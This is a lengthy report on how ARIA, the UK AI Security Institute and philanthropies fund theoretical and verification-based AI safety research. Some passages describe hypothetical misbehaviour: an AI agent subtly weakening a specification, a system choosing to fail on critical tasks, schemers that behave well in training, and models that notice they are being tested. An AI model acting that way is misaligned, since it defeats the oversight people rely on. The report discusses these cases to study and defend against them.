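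Much of the older plan remains a longer-term goal. Ammann still wants specifications that compare an AI system's actions with doing nothing, and controllers with a monitor and a simple backup. She lists power grids, medical devices and transport among the fields the programme might enter as its tools improve. She still hopes that working examples will change what AI safety researchers and regulators think is possible, although they would no longer serve mainly as an argument for gatekeepers.

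The theses differ most in how much they rely on AI systems behaving well. In 2024 Dalrymple planned for systems that might be hostile, surrounding them with verified hardware and limiting what they could communicate. Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without being trusted blindly, but acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Her open questions include whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can reject a hostile agent's bad proof, but it cannot detect whether the agent has subtly weakened the specification.

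### Why proof might favour the defender

Attackers have an advantage in cybersecurity because they need only one way into a system, and defenders have to close them all. Ammann argues that this advantage comes from how people build software today and that formal verification could reverse it.

Her argument applies to what she calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist entirely of data sent to a machine. These attacks succeed by making a program do something its designers did not intend. Suppose a server repeats each message back to the sender and lets the sender state how long the message is. An attacker sends five characters and claims to have sent 500. If the program doesn't check the length, it replies with the five characters and the next 495 in its memory, which may include passwords. A programmer who finds this fault can fix it, but the same mistake may occur in a dozen other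 places. A proof that the program never reads past the end of a message rules out every instance of the mistake.

Proofs have the same limits in cybersecurity as elsewhere. Ammann excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit bad settings, tamper with suppliers or use a machine's physical properties. She cites estimates that pure cyberattacks account for only 30% to 40% of the damage. She still values a robust defence against them at a trillion pounds a year or more, based on a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020. That figure measures the size of the problem and doesn't estimate how much a few verified components could save.

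AI has made the problem more urgent. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to the Society for Technological Advancement, Ammann (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Ammann describes the method as almost mundane. A short script asked the model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that the attack worked.

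Defenders can use the same models to find faults first, and Ammann thinks they should. But an attacker can use a fault immediately, whereas a defender still has to write a fix and install it, often on old machines that cannot easily be switched off. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. This supports Ammann's account of the problem more than her solution, because a verified version of PHP would have helped only if someone had already built it and website owners had switched to it.

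### What verification used to cost

HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is still the best evidence that verified software can withstand real attackers. One of its components, the operating-system core seL4, controls what every other program can reach. If seL4 does this correctly, an attacker who takes over one program cannot use that program to interfere with the others.

The proof of seL4 covered 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years, or one person-year for roughly every 340 lines. At that rate, a million-line program would take 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the work has tended to grow faster than the program. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Few organisations outside defence and aviation would fund that much work.

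Most of this labour goes into finding proofs, which AI can do without anyone having to trust it, as with the certificate for the load. But an AI system that tries millions of proofs may stumble on a fault in the checker that lets a false proof through, so Ammann includes proof checkers among the software she wants teams to verify.

Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues to show that AI can do the searching. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, and for each one an AI model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies programs written in Rust) and 27% in Lean. Part of the gap probably comes from the tools, because Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the user usually has to supply more of it.

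These results come from short, separate tasks for which the models were given the specifications. In a real project, someone has to write the specification, and AI systems do this less reliably, as the faulty specifications for the common elements of two lists and for pairs of numbers showed. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would handle a whole operating system.

A newer result comes closer to real software. In early 2026 the team behind Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proof, to rewrite zlib in Lean. Zlib is a compression library that almost every computer contains. Ammann's letter describes the theorem that they proved about it:

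*decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.*

This guarantee is useful to anyone who stores data, and it covers every possible file. But a program that left all files unchanged would also satisfy it, so it does not establish that zlib compresses anything. The equation covers only compressed files that the library itself produced. An attacker would send a deliberately malformed one, and ruling out harm from that takes a separate guarantee. The result still supports Dalrymple's prediction about general-purpose models, since it did not require an £18 million specialised model.

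### Six weeks to build, one week to attack

ARIA issued its £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify important software. One "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack it.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a published specification. A red team can watch throughout, then has a week to try to break the result. In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and agrees a new, usually harder target with ARIA. Ammann chose this schedule because nobody knows how quickly AI will get better at proof, so any target fixed in 2026 might be too easy or too hard by 2027.

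The staffing shows how much she expects from AI. A typical blue team has two to four people and at most 15 months. At seL4's rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in a six-week build and 1,700 lines over the whole project. They would have to work more than five times as fast as the seL4 team to verify a program of that size. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which could come to about half of the team's grant over seven or eight cycles.

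One of the suggested targets is a control system for networks that use WireGuard, a method of encrypting connections between computers. The control system decides which devices may join the network and what each can reach. Suppose an employee loses a laptop and the company revokes its access. If the laptop's encryption key is being changed at that moment, a flawed program might issue a new key and restore access for whoever has the laptop.

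A tester could try this sequence of events. But a device can be enrolled, approved, given a new key, placed under a new policy or removed, and these five kinds of event can form nearly 10 million different sequences of ten. A proof can cover them all, using the same method as for the sorting program. The team shows that only authorised devices have access at the start, and that if this is true before an event, it is still true afterwards. The proof assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that the list of authorised people is right. If a thief persuades an administrator to approve a new laptop, the system will let the thief in without contradicting the theorem.

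The red team supplements the proof by looking for gaps of this kind. How much its tests add depends on how thoroughly it can attack each system. Under the call, the red team would attack three to five systems at once within a single week. If all eight projects ARIA has since funded are blue teams, it will have even less time for each.

ARIA also attached conditions so that people can check and use the results. Teams own the software they build but must publish its specifications and proofs. If they take no steps to sell or deploy a verified system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the software openly. ARIA turned away projects that would produce only tools, because it wanted each team to deliver a working component.

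The response was evidently good enough for ARIA to exceed its own budget. ARIA gave eight projects a total of £22 million, more than a third of the programme's £59 million. Ammann's team says the projects cover both hardware and software, and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

Another round of applications closed on 31 October. Ammann's team promised decisions by 30 November but warned that it might make no awards. In early December the programme's page still listed eight projects. It reported no results from them, which is unsurprising because the call had set a start date of 1 September. The first joint workshop comes after the third cycle, which would be in early 2027.

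### Adaptation or retreat?

ARIA's decision to cancel the machine-learning grant still looks right. If Dalrymple had gone ahead, a new organisation would have spent its first year hiring people to train models for work that general-purpose models were already starting to do. ARIA lost at most the £1 million it had set aside for proposals. Cancelling was also the honest choice if he expected to reject every applicant, since they would otherwise have finished their bids for nothing.

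There is also a good practical case for cybersecurity. The objections to mathematical guarantees are weakest for software, and testing it gives quick results. A blue team learns within eight weeks whether its component survived, while the builders of a grid controller might wait years for the rare event that tests it. Dalrymple gave this as a reason for the change, because he had come to expect AI to transform society sooner and thought the programme therefore had to be useful sooner.

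Neither point shows that the programme still addresses its original question of how to let a very capable AI system act in the world without having to trust it. A verified firewall can stop such a system from breaking into a power station, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the system to run the station and needs to know whether its decisions are safe. Faster AI progress makes the original question more pressing, so it can't be why the programme set that question aside. The reason must be that an international agreement now looks less likely, which ARIA has asserted but hardly argued for in public.

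The two aims overlap. The containment in Dalrymple's original scheme required the kind of software that the blue teams are now working on, and at least one of the eight projects is about containing AI agents. ARIA also invited proposals to secure the computers that run AI models, where an intruder could steal a model or tamper with its answers. Dalrymple wanted the wider toolkit to help people supervise AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves, which is closer to the original question than building a firewall is.

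But containment was only half of the 2024 plan. The other half was to use a contained system to produce controllers that come with proofs about the physical world, and ARIA has postponed most of that work. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, which could bring physical systems back. Any new projects would have to move quickly, because the programme ends that December and the pharmaceutical team's groundwork alone took more than 80 interviews.

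## What do government AI safety institutes fund?

Since 2024 AISI, the British institute that tests advanced AI models, has offered outside researchers up to £36 million through three grant schemes, with companies and foundations contributing part of the money. The first scheme included almost no theory, but the largest, the Alignment Project, supports theoretical work as well as experiments and measurements. ARIA is one of its backers.

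### Twenty grants for a more resilient society

AISI announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to help society cope with the risks of using AI in hospitals, banks, transport and other essential services. Universities, businesses and non-profits sent in more than 300 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI made the final choice. By June 2025 it had selected 20 projects for up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

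A project's main product decides whether it counts as theoretical or empirical, and it counts as mixed if it promises both kinds of product or could go either way. Judging by the titles and AISI's short summary, the 20 projects divide as follows:

- One is theoretical.
- One is mixed. It covers "formulations, evaluations, and certification" for AI agents that operate computers.
- Five are empirical. Three of them study how AI agents compete or cooperate, one the privacy risks of AI that works out where a photograph was taken, and one the use of artificial data in developing self-driving cars.
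- Thirteen are neither. Most of these study workplaces, public services and the law, and a few build software.

Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang of the University of Oxford lead the theoretical project, which is about hard choices. AI systems that make decisions usually give each option a score, so either one option is better or the two are exactly equal. Chang, a philosopher, argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in law would tip the choice towards law, but it usually doesn't. An AI system that recognised parity might leave the choice to a person instead of picking whichever option scored slightly higher.

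Another reader might move a few projects between the last two groups, but theory would remain a very small part of the scheme. This fits the scheme's purpose. A study of how hospitals should supervise AI, for example, depends more on access to hospitals than on theorems.

### Money for urgent security problems

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects at £50,000 to £200,000 each. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards stop people from misusing AI, control keeps systems that act on their own under human oversight, and alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Academic institutions and non-profits in any country could apply until 1 August, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

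The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised grants to researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". The terms in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* also required "clear pathways to impact" and research that would not happen without the grant, a property economists call additionality. This last condition is sensible but hard to enforce, since every applicant has a reason to claim that nobody else will fund the work.

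A theorist could apply under the alignment area and might need no more than £200,000. But the proposal had to lead to something that AISI or others could use, which is easier to show for work that improves a safeguard than for work that refines a definition.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger than either of these schemes. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, which was already a substantial addition to the field's funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before.

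By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. The department gave no figures for their contributions, so the £27 million does not measure the British government's spending on alignment research.

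Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average is about £450,000, more than twice the largest grant either of the other schemes offered. Winners can also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund. The first is to find ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the second is to find ways to design systems that don't attempt them.

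Companies, universities and non-profits could apply to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver it. Unlike the Challenge Fund's criteria, these did not include additionality.

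The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited only 101 full proposals. AISI therefore rejected about seven in eight applications on the basis of a few pages, at a stage it had planned to complete in only a week. Experimenters can usually explain in 500 words what they will test, but it is harder to explain in that space why unfamiliar mathematics might matter, particularly to a reviewer from another field.

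Each of the 101 shortlisted teams worked with an AISI researcher for about four weeks to improve its proposal before an independent panel assessed it, and 60 won grants. Each backer could also score proposals by its own criteria, and AISI did not tell applicants how much those scores would count. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers when applications opened, so companies that build or sell AI may have had some influence over which safety research got funded.

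In February 2026 AISI said that a second round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it still expected to offer other academic grants. This left no second round for teams that had missed the first or whose theorems had led to new questions.

### Canada and other countries

Canada also funds AI safety research publicly, partly through the British fund. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Amii (2026), a machine-learning institute in Alberta, reports that the programme is funding four Canadian researchers whose projects belong to the Alignment Project.

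Two of the four, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are fellows of Amii. Each gets $165,000 for a year (roughly £90,000 if these are Canadian dollars), with the option of a second year. The other two work at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Joining the Alignment Project lets Canada support its own researchers without recruiting separate reviewers, but it also makes those researchers depend on AISI's decision whether to hold another round.

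Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the backers in February 2026. No other country's institute is among them, though the American and Japanese institutes, for example, may support outside research in other ways. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is also paying for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, to spend two years studying whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

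### How much of the Alignment Project is theory?

AISI and the winners' institutions have described at least eight of the 60 projects in enough detail to classify them. AISI chose three of these to illustrate its range. Of the other five, two are Canadian and one is the project in Tübingen. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the remaining two. Under the same rule as before, with building new AI systems counted as empirical, two of the eight projects are theoretical, three are mixed and three are empirical.

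| Leaders | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned AI system | Theoretical |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Incentives and information around AI systems | Theoretical |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Mixed |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Mixed |
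| Jiang | Estimating how often rare failures occur | Mixed |
| Kong | Correcting unwanted behaviour while a model is in use | Empirical |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect | Empirical |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models' awareness of being tested | Empirical |

The mixed projects depend on theory to different degrees. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study a training method for neural networks called Energy Conserving Descent. Many different settings can make a network perform well, and it is hard to predict which ones training will find. Silverstein helped design the method so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that distribution gives one kind of solution ten times the weight of another, training should find it about ten times as often. The project will test whether the method works on a meaningful scale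 and whether researchers can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

Bei Jiang's project addresses one of Dalrymple's main complaints about testing, that it misses rare failures. Other fields have statistical methods for rare events. Hydrologists, for example, estimate the size of a once-in-200-years flood from perhaps 50 years of records by fitting a curve to the largest recorded floods. Jiang wants to use such methods to estimate rare errors in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These methods could make tests far more informative, but the estimates are reliable only if the worst cases follow the same pattern as the milder ones.

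These eight projects show that AISI pays for some research whose main product is mathematics, and that theory contributes to several of its other projects. They do not show how much of the whole fund is theoretical, because they are not a random sample. AISI picked three for variety, and the other five are ones whose institutions publicised their awards. None is led from Britain, which is unlikely to be true of all 60. Even in a random sample, finding two theoretical projects out of eight would be consistent with a share anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half. Theory's share of the money may also differ widely from its share of the projects, because the largest grants are 20 times the smallest and theorists often need little computing.

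AISI meant to attract theorists. It organised its research agenda by academic discipline and arranged the areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Complexity theory, game theory and learning theory each have their own section, while the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the benchmarks section as being about turning alignment problems into concrete, measurable tasks. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The Alignment Project said when introducing the agenda that it had deliberately concentrated on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates".

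In statements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, endorsed it for seeking provable guarantees. Lincoln thinks such guarantees are appropriate because a solution has to survive optimisation pressure, meaning it has to keep working when a capable system searches hard for ways around it.

### A different kind of theory

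The AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for guarantees about scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable AI systems. Complexity theory studies how much computation it takes to solve a problem or check an answer. It can also prove that some methods cannot work, which would save researchers from pursuing them.

A classic example from computer science shows how a weak judge can supervise a strong system. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, far more than a person could check. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If their values match, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise it arises in the first. The judge repeats this on the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step remains, which the judge can check by hand. As long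 as one system is honest, the judge gets the right answer with almost no calculation.

Arguments in ordinary language are harder to check in this way. An honest system may detect that the conclusion of a thousand-step argument is false but be unable to identify which step is wrong, so the judge has no specific step to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and AISI's alignment team treats it as a central obstacle.

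Even a solution would leave a gap, according to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a paper from the AI Security Institute. Learning theory would usually guarantee that a trained system succeeds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. Suppose that ε is 0.1% and the system handles 10,000 tasks, ten of which are critical. If it makes ten mistakes at random, the chance that any of them affects a critical task is only about 1%. But if the system could choose where to fail, it could get all ten critical tasks wrong and still succeed 99.9% of the time. Dalrymple objected to judging AI systems by their average results for the same reason.

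AISI's team therefore wants better asymptotic guarantees, which describe what a system would do after ideal training, and ways to show that real training has come close enough to the ideal for those guarantees to matter. It expects the results to join other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The wider agenda also treats learning theory as a source of practical methods. The AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* points out that a model can do well on its training task and still act unsafely elsewhere, for example when its circumstances change or someone gives it a malicious prompt.

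The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is about what incentives would lead AI agents to behave well when they act strategically. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working on this. One of their topics is memory, because designers can make an AI system forget things on purpose. Suppose a company has an AI agent work out how much the company can afford to pay for a machine, then sends the agent to negotiate the price. If the agent forgets the budget before it meets the seller, it cannot reveal the figure, however cleverly the seller asks. Humans cannot forget on demand, so economists have had little reason to study how best to use this ability.

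This work differs from the mathematics ARIA has funded. Dalrymple wanted to prove things about a powerful AI system's output in a formal world model, so that people would not have to trust the system. AISI's theorists ask under what conditions people can rely on the system itself, including on questions that nobody can specify formally. Their approach could therefore apply to chatbots and medical advisers, where the objections to guaranteed safe AI are strongest. But its guarantees depend on how training went, unlike those of a proof certificate.

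The difference is clear in LawZero's project, Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, much as in Dalrymple's scheme, but they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains its checker, so the checker may make mistakes that a small, formally verified proof checker would not, but it can also consider claims that no formal language can yet express.

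The two programmes still have people and subjects in common. Vanessa Kosoy's project for ARIA also uses learning theory to deal with worst cases. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, joined Safeguarded AI as its scientific director and advises the Alignment Project. His three roles show how small this part of the field is, although outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

### Why a testing institute prefers measurement

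AISI's mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding" of how safe advanced AI systems are, according to ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*. Ministers need to know what a particular model can do, often before its release and within weeks. If testers find that a model helps novices carry out cyberattacks, a minister can act at once. A theorem about ideal training doesn't help with this decision until someone shows that the model's actual training was close enough to the ideal.

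Dalrymple's programme thesis divided the work between the two bodies on similar lines. AISI would do work relevant to policy now, and ARIA would fund research that might pay off in three to ten years. The division is sensible because an institute with an urgent question to answer every month will usually put off a project with no result due for five years. It also means that if AISI keeps strictly to its part, theoretical research depends on ARIA for funding.

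AISI's grant terms encourage measurement too. In both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, it normally pays monthly in arrears, after winners have reported on their milestones. An experimental team can promise to test five models by March, but a mathematician can't guarantee a proof of a conjecture by then, and may make the most progress by disproving it. Theorists can offer milestones such as a survey, a simpler case or a draft paper, but the payments then reward steady output more than a difficult result. AISI also wanted "clear, tangible outputs" from the Alignment Project and asked applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. ARIA's plan for a dissertation-length definition of a formal language might have done badly against those criteria.

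AISI nevertheless chose to fund theory, probably in part because some of its own staff work on it. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise them. Because he is interested in such questions, theorists have an ally inside a testing institute, much as they had in Dalrymple at ARIA.

The division of labour between ARIA and AISI had become less clear by the end of 2025. AISI launched a fund for long-term questions in July, and in November ARIA changed the direction of its programme, partly to make it useful sooner. ARIA kept its theory teams, so the two bodies did not exchange roles, but theorists seeking public money can no longer assume that ARIA will wait longer for results than AISI.

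The newest funding seems to be mainly for AISI's original task. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Straits Times reported the increase as part of a plan to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and described AISI as the body that tests the most powerful models before release. Its article gave no breakdown of the money and did not mention grants. A separate £100 million will pay for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. Some of the £120 million may still reach outside researchers, because AISI said in August that it expected to run more academic grant programmes, but theorists will have to compete for it with researchers working on threats that ministers want to deal with now.

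## Had philanthropy narrowed the room for theory?

Philanthropic funders kept funding theoretical AI safety research between 2022 and 2026, and the largest of them explicitly invited it in 2025. Most of what they asked for was experimental, though, and two kinds of theory were harder to get funded than the rest. One funder set a high bar for research on what it means to be an agent. Another refused to consider most formal verification, partly because ARIA was going to fund it.

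The complaint that philanthropy narrowed the room for theory can mean that theory's share of the money fell, that the amount spent on it fell, or that funders stopped asking for it. These can happen separately. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on AI safety in one year, including $2 million on theory, and $40 million a few years later, including $4 million on theory. The amount spent on theory has doubled, but its share has halved from 20% to 10%. The funder could also invite theory proposals in every call and fund none of them.

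### What the largest funder asked for

In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited alignment researchers to apply for up to $750,000 over two years for projects that worked with deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Mathematicians whose ideas were not applicable to such systems had little reason to apply. The grants came to $14.5 million in April 2022, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

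The 2025 call was broader. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, for work in 21 areas. It starred eight areas as favourites and put a dagger on three for which it would have a "high bar". Under the rule used for AISI's grants, which goes by the main product of the research, the areas divide like this:

| Open Philanthropy's marking | Theoretical | Mixed | Mainly empirical |
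|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite (8 areas) | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| None (10 areas) | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| High bar (3 areas) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The theoretical area is the study of inductive biases. The mixed ones are estimating rare misbehaviour, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. Someone else might classify one or two areas differently, such as the one on toy models, but most would still be experimental. The table shows that this call explicitly invited theorists, which the 2021 call had not clearly done. It counts topics, so it does not show how Open Philanthropy spent the $40 million.

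An inductive bias is a tendency of the training process to find some solutions rather than others when many fit the data. Suppose that in every training example the answer that pleases the assessor is also the helpful one. A model that aims to please and a model that aims to help then score equally well, and the bias determines which of them training produces. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call, Open Philanthropy asked theorists how likely training is to produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. It suggested a project on the "speed prior", a preference for solutions that need little computation. A schemer needs extra computation to work out when to pretend, so a speed prior might make scheming less likely. Theorists would have to find out whether real training has any such preference.

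Open Philanthropy required applicants to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic cases, and to check that real neural networks do not commonly violate their theorems. It also preferred that they test a theory on toy models and then on language models as early as possible. Every project had to study large language models or offer insights that might transfer to them. Much of the mathematics that ARIA has funded, such as Capucci and Myers's rules for joining certified machines, would probably not have met that last condition.

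The starred topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds was estimating how often a model misbehaves when the misbehaviour is too rare to observe. If a model misbehaves on one input in ten million, a researcher would have to test about 30 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers who can look inside the model might need far fewer. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever some internal quantity exceeds 5.2, and over ordinary inputs that quantity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers could estimate the mean and standard deviation from a few thousand inputs, then use the curve to calculate that the quantity exceeds 5.2 on one input in ten million.

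The weak point is the assumption about the curve's shape. A logistic curve with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar near the middle, but it puts the chance at about 8 in 100,000, 800 times higher. Open Philanthropy most wanted theorists to enter this area, but because of this weakness it preferred test cases in which the rare event is still common enough to count by brute force, so that researchers could check their estimates by experiment.

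### A high bar for research on agency

Researchers who study the foundations of agency ask what makes something an agent and whether a mind that could rewrite itself would keep its goals. Their work has little in common with formal verification, which tries to prove that a given system meets a given requirement. They ask what it would mean for a system to have a goal at all, and may never produce a statement precise enough for a proof checker.

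Open Philanthropy was willing to fund this work but discouraged most people from applying. It said the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also described progress on agency as extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", though it conceded that this was partly because the research concerns powerful systems that do not exist yet. Applicants needed a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and preferably some connection to experiments.

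Open Philanthropy gave almost word for word the same warning about work on more transparent neural networks, which is mostly engineering, so it was not rejecting theory as such. Applicants for that work had to end up building a working language model, and they still faced the high bar.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, was for many years the best-known centre for research on agency. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for it in 2020, but MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2024. If research on agency now receives less money, part of the reason may be that the main recipient moved to other work.

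### Why Schmidt Sciences left formal verification out

Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, went further than Open Philanthropy by excluding a kind of theory altogether. Its draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), ruled out "conventional formal verification methods". The funder doubted that these methods could yet establish any important safety property of the largest language models, and added that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to fund such research.

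The doubt about large models is reasonable, but it hardly applies to Dalrymple's plan, which was to prove properties of a model's output without verifying the model itself. The remark about ARIA is more relevant here. Schmidt Sciences was drawing up its first AI safety agenda and stayed out of formal verification partly because the state was already funding it, which reverses the usual account that the state stepped in after philanthropy withdrew. Open Philanthropy did not list formal verification among its 21 areas either, although it said it expected to fund some work outside them. Neither agenda is evidence that a funder had once supported formal verification and then dropped it.

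Schmidt Sciences was open to mathematics. It invited ideas from statistics, theoretical computer science and metrology (the science of measurement) for quantifying how safe a system is. It also asked what proofs about a single agent's safety imply about a group of agents, which is close to the problem Capucci and Myers work on. It excluded red-teaming because it regarded that as engineering, not basic science.

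It made an exception for certified robustness, a special case of formal verification that it considered promising. As an example of a guarantee that is already possible, it cited a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose an image classifier must not misread a stop sign because someone has altered the picture slightly. The method adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and goes with the majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a fraction *p* of the copies come out as "stop sign", no alteration smaller than

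*R = σ × z(p)*

can change the majority. Here *z(p)* is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, then *z(p)* is 1.28 and *R* is 0.64. A change of that size shifts the cloud of noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case this reduces the "stop sign" vote from 90% to 50%, so any smaller change leaves "stop sign" with a majority. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works for a network of any size, unlike conventional verification. But the guarantee covers only small changes to pixels, not a large sticker on the sign, and it doesn't establish that the original answer was right.

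In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced the first awards from its AI safety science program, which went to 27 projects and averaged about $370,000. Its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), describes the projects' aim as "concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing and evaluating language models. "Foundational" in the title seems to refer to the science of testing, not to definitions and theorems.

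The next call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), was narrower. It offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months on models that do extra computation while they answer a question. It excluded "broad alignment theory" and formal verification unless they had to do with such models, but it applied the same condition to experiments on how to train models, and it listed theoretical analyses among the results it would accept. The short deadline probably put off more theorists than the exclusions did.

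By 2026 formal verification was no longer on the list. It is unclear whether ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity had anything to do with this change. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) includes questions about what a weak overseer can reliably verify about a stronger model, and which problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple's proof certificates rely on that difference. The grants also became larger and longer. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for one to three years.

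The new agenda leans away from theory in one area, scalable oversight, which has until now been mostly theoretical. Schmidt Sciences wants to "catalyze" experiments on it because models have become capable enough to test the proposed methods. It similarly asks which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice. It is natural to test an established theory this way, but someone has to produce the theory first. Schmidt Sciences also funds some theorists indirectly, as one of the backers of AISI's Alignment Project.

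### Where the money went

The clearest evidence that philanthropists kept funding theory is the individual grants Open Philanthropy made outside its funding calls. Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, lists a grant of $1.65 million over three years to the University of Texas at Austin for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity. AISI later included computational complexity in its own agenda. The grant averages $550,000 a year, which is more than the total value of the average Alignment Project award.

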